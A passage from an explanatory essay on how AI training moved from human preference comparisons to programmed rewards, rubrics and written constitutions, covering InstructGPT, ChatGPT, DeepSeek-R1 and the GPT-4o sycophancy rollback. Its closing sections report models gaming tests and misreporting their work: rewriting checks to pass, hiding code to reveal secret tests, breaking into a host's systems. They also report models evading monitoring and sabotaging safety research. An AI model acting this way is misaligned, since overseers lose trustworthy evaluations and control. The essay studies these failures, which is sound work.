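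Leike later divided alignment taxes into three types. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability, like the one on translation. A *development tax* is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, and a *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before it is ready to release. He proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for the loss. If a company has to generate two answers to every request and keep the better one to get back to the old standard, it pays a tax of 100%. If it has to generate four answers for a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike put it at 40%, but those tasks would have needed one attempt each anyway.)

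Delay may be the part of the alignment tax that matters most to a company with competitors. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. Leike thought that OpenAI could then produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing its code and data. A company starting from nothing would have had no code or data to reuse, which may help explain why some early competitors took shortcuts.

### Whose preferences?

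The InstructGPT team cautioned that its procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors were mainly English speakers, and over 96% of the prompts were in English. OpenAI's customers also influenced the result through the prompts they sent.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions given to contractors. The researchers had told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected this was why the model sometimes responded to a simple question by saying there was no one answer and listing several possibilities.

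In its announcement, OpenAI said it used human preferences because safety and alignment problems are complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics don't fully capture them. This resembles the argument from value complexity, but a company that cared only about selling a useful writing assistant would have had the same reason.

### What customers were using

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, after more than a year of offering them in beta. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Leike told Axios, "To get to what humans want, [you] have to get humans in the system." He told Kahn that human reviewers and the customers who had tested the models much preferred their answers, though OpenAI published no figures for the customers' preferences. He also said that the model would still sometimes ignore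 an instruction or produce toxic text, and that someone could easily use its tendency to follow instructions to make it more racist or sexist.

However, the models that OpenAI sold under the InstructGPT name for most of 2022 weren't trained with the procedure in the paper. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to the announcement that the deployed models used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which few readers noticed. One researcher spent months discussing strange behaviour that RLHF had supposedly caused in one of these models, text-davinci-002, then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained it that way and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Some people later accused OpenAI of misleading them.

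OpenAI called the other method FeedME. It is supervised fine-tuning on answers that contractors wrote and model answers that contractors rated 7 out of 7. Contractors still decide which answers the model imitates, but the method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. Leike said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and that very few, if any, came from models that had only been pretrained. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up some of its effects by imitating their answers.

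This weakens a simple commercial explanation of the shift. Paying customers wanted a model that did what they asked, and for about ten months OpenAI gave them one without training it against a learned reward. On 28 November 2022 it released text-davinci-003, which was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. OpenAI could already sell a model trained with supervised learning, so it presumably thought the improvement was worth the extra work.

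### A low-key research preview

Two days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, calling it a low-key research preview. Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and the older GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT looked so bad by comparison that staff could hardly imagine anyone wanting it. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot. Brockman expected GPT-4 to be the model that changed things, and he saw ChatGPT mainly as a chance to get the servers and software ready for it.

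Demand then broke nearly all of the company's systems, including the login page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said they couldn't recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

If Brockman's memory is right, OpenAI didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, so that can't have been why it chose RLHF. OpenAI had already faced commercial pressure on a smaller scale from its API customers. After ChatGPT launched, companies that had taken no part in the earlier research also came under commercial pressure to match it.

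### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

A company under pressure to match ChatGPT needed a useful assistant. Whether it also needed human comparisons depends on how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued about the size of that contribution in early 2023.

In response to the charge that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers had other ways to patch the obvious problems. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited at least half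 of that effect to RLHF. As far as he knew, no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, though he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano pointed to other differences between ChatGPT and its predecessors. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for the public, while the earlier models were mainly for software developers, and it was much easier to access. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, without most people noticing. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues. He also expected that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, since the team he believed had built ChatGPT, under John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning.

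The dispute over the $10 billion figure turned out to be partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised this total by 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about how much credit RLHF deserved.

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of text-davinci-002, the supervised model, with text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives figures, although the company had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback and so had an interest in the result. When the prompt included four labelled examples, the supervised model classified 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model was far more accurate than the supervised model, and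 about as accurate as the supervised model had been with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at writing rhyming verse. Its answers were about 65% longer, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the supervised model.

These results suggest that both men could have been partly right. A software developer can write four examples once and put them in every prompt, so RLHF brought the API's customers a fairly small gain. The RLHF model did best on bare questions, which are what members of the public type into a chat window. But the test is small, and the two models may have differed in other ways, since OpenAI warned in its list of models that their training data could vary.

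The InstructGPT experiments also seem to support Habryka's view. Contractors preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning to both. But as with the summaries in 2020, the two methods didn't get equal human effort. The supervised model learned from demonstrations on 13,000 prompts, while the reward model learned from rankings on 33,000. The supervised baseline also relied on preference learning, because the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose it from several versions.

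For the same paper, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two collections of standard academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the model trained to imitate contractors' answers to 13,000 prompts. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitation model's advantage probably came from training on the kinds of request that customers made. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, while academic tasks tend to be easy to score, such as classifying a text.

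Meta's LIMA, a 2023 language model, was a competent assistant even though its supervised fine-tuning used only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference data. This supports Christiano's view that good dialogues could have been enough. Habryka objected that such dialogues are hard to produce and give a company less control over details, such as keeping the assistant away from controversial remarks. Christiano replied that written examples specify behaviour more finely than ratings do, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

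Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two methods might differ only slightly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they prevent bad ones. An imitator is trained only on good answers, whereas a reward model is also trained on answers that people ranked low. This difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because a few terrible answers can do more damage than many dull ones.

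Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, looked like a test of this idea. In February 2023 it became notorious for hostile and erratic conversations. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF gives a commercially viable product and supervised training on conversations does not, and he predicted that Microsoft would have to turn to RLHF. But nobody in the argument knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Habryka was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, who also pointed out that Bing could search the web and that users were deliberately putting up pages to steer its behaviour. Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, and noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without RLHF, did not.

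ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its base model, training examples, chat format and free access as well as in RLHF, so Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only difference. He has the better argument about the worst answers, where tests on Yelp reviews are little help, but the Sydney case is too uncertain to settle the question.

If the guesses about Sydney are correct, pressure to release an assistant can also work against preference learning. A company in a hurry will use whatever training it can set up quickly, and collecting rankings, training a reward model and getting reinforcement learning to run reliably all take time. Commercial pressure favours human comparisons only where they improve a product enough over good examples alone to justify the delay. The switch from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 suggests that by the end of 2022 OpenAI thought the improvement was large enough.

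### When the users became the judges

An assistant with hundreds of millions of users also gives its developer a new source of preferences. ChatGPT's users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, unpaid, to answers to their own questions. InstructGPT had relied on contractors who had passed a test, followed written instructions and mostly judged answers to other people's questions.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

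By then, OpenAI was training its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed.

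Some invented numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose someone describes a poor business plan, and the model could answer candidly or with flattery. If the total reward is the main score plus a weight times the rating that users would be likely to give, then:

| Answer | Main score | Likely user rating | Total with weight 0.3 | Total with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.06 | 2.2 |
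| Flattering | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Training favours the candid answer at the smaller weight and the flattering one at the larger weight, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.63, but the formula contains no indication that this value is dangerous.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it also measured what users liked. If people enjoy flattery enough to give it a thumbs-up,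 they will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It presented ratings as an ordinary part of how the company trained its models, whereas the fuller account describes them as an additional reward signal that came with this update. Ryan Lowe, who had led the work on InstructGPT and had since left OpenAI, was struck that this was the first time the company had used such a reward. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky" because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

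OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials look good. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

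## Checkable rewards and written principles: where human comparisons were replaced

By 2025, OpenAI was rewarding its models for correct answers as well as for answers that users liked. Other developers did the same, and for mathematics and programming they often computed the reward with an ordinary program, much as engineers had before 2017. We can use this return to programmed rewards to test explanations of why people had moved away from them.

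If engineers had abandoned hand-coded rewards because they believed in value fragility, they should have avoided programmed rewards even when these became convenient, and more so as models grew more capable. If they dropped them because good rewards were too hard to write by hand, they should use the cheapest signal that is good enough for each task. This second prediction is easier to satisfy, because "good enough" is vague enough to fit almost any choice. But it would fail if developers kept paying for human comparisons on problems that a program could mark, or went back to scoring essays by word overlap.

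### Marking answers with a program

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its usual name, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Tülu 3 is a family of openly published language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team kept the training objective of RLHF and put a checking program in place of the reward model:

$$R(x,y) = v(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}, \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

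The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the model that training started with.

For GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the checker takes the last number in the model's answer and compares it with the known solution. For example, if a problem asks how many glue sticks a class of 24 pupils needs when they work in groups of 4 and each group needs 3 sticks, the checker compares the last number with 18.

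| Model's answer | Last number | Reward before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 ÷ 4 = 6 groups, and 6 × 3 = 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 24 × 3 = 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 24 − 3 − 3 = 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 6 groups need 18 sticks, or 2 boxes of 9 | 9 | 0 |

The third answer is nonsense but ends on the right number, while the fourth is right but ends on the wrong number. So the checker is also a proxy. It works because, over thousands of problems, sound arithmetic is the most reliable way to end on the right number.

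The team used about 30,000 problems. Half were mathematics, and the other half were requests with a condition that a program can check, such as a limit on length. This training came last, after supervised fine-tuning and training on comparisons. The scores of the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, show what each stage contributed:

| Stage | MATH (competition problems) | AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge prefers the model's answers) |
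|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.4% | 30.4% |
| After training on comparisons | 59.9% | 49.8% |
| After verifiable rewards | 67.3% | 51.4% |

Comparisons greatly improved the model's conversation and slightly damaged its mathematics. The checker more than repaired the mathematics and made little difference to conversation.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict on the arithmetic problems. They advise against it because the results were worse and noisier than with the checker alone. They had already trained the reward model, so they weren't dropping it to save labour. Over-optimisation still occurred, however. When the team weakened the penalty on drift and let the model drift further, its average score across all the tests usually fell.

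### DeepSeek's rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the experiment that made verifiable rewards popular. DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, or code that passed a set of tests. A second rule, with the same weight, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside designated tags, but neither rule assessed the reasoning itself.

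The model answered each question 16 times, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so that only correctness varies. If 4 of them are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model, which can already solve some problems by luck or partial skill, because an untrained network would almost never produce a correct proof or program.

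R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches.

Saving labour doesn't explain why DeepSeek chose a program over a reward model, because a reward model fitted to a sample of hand-marked answers could also have marked the rest. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. At two minutes each, roughly the time a person took to compare summaries in 2020, marking them all by hand would have taken 177,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million at the US minimum wage. DeepSeek puts the cost of computing at $202,000.

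DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on an earlier model, describes the same policy of using rules wherever possible because they are hard to manipulate. For questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing, DeepSeek used a learned reward. The fear that a strong optimiser would exploit a flawed proxy therefore led the engineers towards coded rewards in this case.

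R1-Zero was a poor assistant because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples, then added another rule that rewarded the model for the share of its words in the intended language. This is a hand-coded reward for something people prefer, and it takes one line of arithmetic. DeepSeek kept it even though it made the model slightly worse at coding.

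Helpfulness and safety can't be checked automatically in the same way, so DeepSeek trained reward models for both. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's competitive programming results fell.

Even this final stage was not quite learning from human preferences. For the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek's V3 model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which V3 rated one answer clearly better. The safety reward came from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines.

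R1-Zero's success doesn't show how much it matters that the checker's rewards are correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. For those models, training may mostly bring out skills they had already learned in pretraining.

### Checklists where there is no answer key

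Verifiable rewards are useful only where there is a known truth to check against, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner needs a good explanation, and good explanations don't all end on the same number. A *rubric* breaks the judgment into a checklist. A language model reads the answer, decides whether each item holds, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this version:

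$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, negative for things the answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the item holds and 0 if not. An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for explaining the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, 2 for naming another painkiller, and −4 for telling the reader to stop taking the blood thinner:

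| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk and suggests a pharmacist | (5 + 3 + 4) / 14 | 0.86 |
| Covers everything, but says to stop the blood thinner | (5 + 3 + 2) / 14 | 0.71 |
| Explains the risk and nothing else | (5 + 4) / 14 | 0.64 |
| Blank | 4 / 14 | 0.29 |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the short, safe one. Doubling the penalty to −8 reverses their order, but a blank answer then earns 0.44 for avoiding the mistake. OpenAI's researchers faced the same difficulties with the weights in their backflip rule. The only difference is that the terms now include criteria such as "Explains the risk of bleeding", which no programmer could easily compute but a language model can usually recognise.

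Models can write the checklists too. To avoid costly human annotation, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's models to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items, with each item weighted by a label such as "Essential" or "Pitfall".

Judging is also cheap. In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), the judge model cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Based on the reported settings, that covered 12,800 answers with about seven rubric items each, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. By comparison, two minutes of a person's time at the US minimum wage costs 24 cents. The trained model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. When a different model graded fresh answers, it also found a gain, but the result was inconclusive, so some of the original gain may reflect how the first judge model scores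 answers.

### Goals in plain language

Anthropic had already replaced part of its human feedback in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels marking harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles and had a language model apply it.

The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In one example, someone asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The new version called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite with principles drawn at random, then trained a pretrained model to imitate the final answers.

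In the second stage, the assistant wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests. A model chose the better answer in each pair according to a written principle, and these choices trained a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

Bai and colleagues did this partly to save labour, but they had other reasons. Their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation, because the people judging it had rewarded evasion. To train it towards a different goal, they would have had to collect new labels. They also expected to need AI help to supervise systems that outperform people at some tasks. Finally, they wanted outsiders to be able to see what an assistant was trained for by reading ten sentences, instead of tens of thousands of comparisons whose combined effect nobody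 could summarise.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm, but the test somewhat favoured it. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older labels had rewarded evasion. The result may be due as much to the better instruction as to the change from human to AI judges.

Unlike a reward in code, a principle in plain language can use words that no one has formally defined. In one prompt, Anthropic asked the model to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". To compute a score for that, a programmer would have to define each of those words for every possible text. The model instead relies on what it has learned from a vast amount of writing about how people use them. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had warned that there is no ghost in the machine to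 work out what a programmer meant, but a language model can now do part of that.

For the same reason, the constitution's shortness is not evidence that human values are simple. A machine would learn almost nothing from ten sentences if it didn't already have a detailed model of language and human life. Most of the information is in the network's parameters, and the sentences refer to it.

Plain language has drawbacks that code doesn't. The checker for the glue-stick problem gives the same answer the same mark every time, and anyone can find out why. The effect of the word "harmful" depends on which model applies it, so the same constitution may produce a different assistant when the developer changes the judge. A judge can also misapply a principle without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's method, the principles affect the assistant's second stage of training only through a reward model, which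 the assistant can exploit like any other.

By 2025, developers also relied on the assistant itself to apply written rules. OpenAI says that reasoning at length before answering helps its o3 and o4-mini models follow specific guidelines and policies. The rest of the training can still override a written rule, as it did with the rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### When the checker is wrong

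A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists passes them all. A capable model can find such gaps, and sometimes it can access the tests themselves.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases of this for MIRI, which now campaigns on the dangers of AI. The cases include notes that OpenAI's models wrote to themselves during training, such as "We can circumvent verify to always return true." If such a trick works, it earns the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

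METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent models often did this on its research-engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 stood out, and the task most open to abuse was to make a training script run faster. METR also tried asking for honest work. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
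|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 attempts per row. If so, the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three attempts and may be chance. But even 20 attempts would have been enough to show it if asking had worked well.

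A year later, cheating spoiled one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

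| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust, and it cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The automatic tests can't be used to choose between the first row and the last, because the cheating attempts passed them. A person has to decide what counts as solving the task, so a reward that was supposed to need no human judgment still requires it.

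The evidence on whether better models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies that found they mostly do and one that found the opposite. But the cheating has become more elaborate. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts tests and AI models, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

### Right answers and good values

Developers did use programmed rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps and used learned preferences in R1's training for only 400, which is the opposite of what the fragility explanation predicts.

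Tractability fits the pattern much better. DeepSeek used a program for mathematics, a word count for language mixing and a learned reward for creative writing, and other teams used checklists for medical advice. Nobody in these cases paid people to compare answers that a program could mark. But the tractability account needs amending, because a signal now has to withstand heavy optimisation to be good enough, which was DeepSeek's first reason for preferring rules. Cost was also not Anthropic's only reason for writing a constitution.

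A defender of the fragility argument can reply that this was not a fair test, because the argument is about human values and the solution to an equation is not a human value. In mathematics, as in Go, a short rule can state nearly everything the trainer wants from the task. For harmlessness and good writing, developers turned to language models that had absorbed human judgments from text, rather than going back to formulas like ROUGE. This is roughly what one would expect if human values are complex.

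That reply seems right, so the return of programmed rewards doesn't refute fragility. But fragility is a poor explanation of the original shift. Engineers were willing to optimise an explicit reward whenever they had a decent one, so a general fear of nearly right goals can't have been their reason for turning to human preferences.

The reply also assumes that a reward for a task stays separate from a model's values, and two studies by Anthropic cast doubt on this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack by exploiting a flaw in a coding test also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

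Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*, worked better. The model can still exploit the faulty reward, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so, and the bad behaviour spreads much less. Researchers don't understand well why this works, and others have since found gaps in the technique. Still, it suggests that the damage depends on how wrong the reward is and also on what the model learns from its situation, a factor that the mathematical versions of the fragility argument leave out.

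For the later study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 environments from real production training that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it remained well behaved where there was no clear grader. This suggests that training on faulty checkers made the model willing to do almost anything for a score without ruining its conduct everywhere. How reassuring this is depends on how often a deployed model believes it is being graded.
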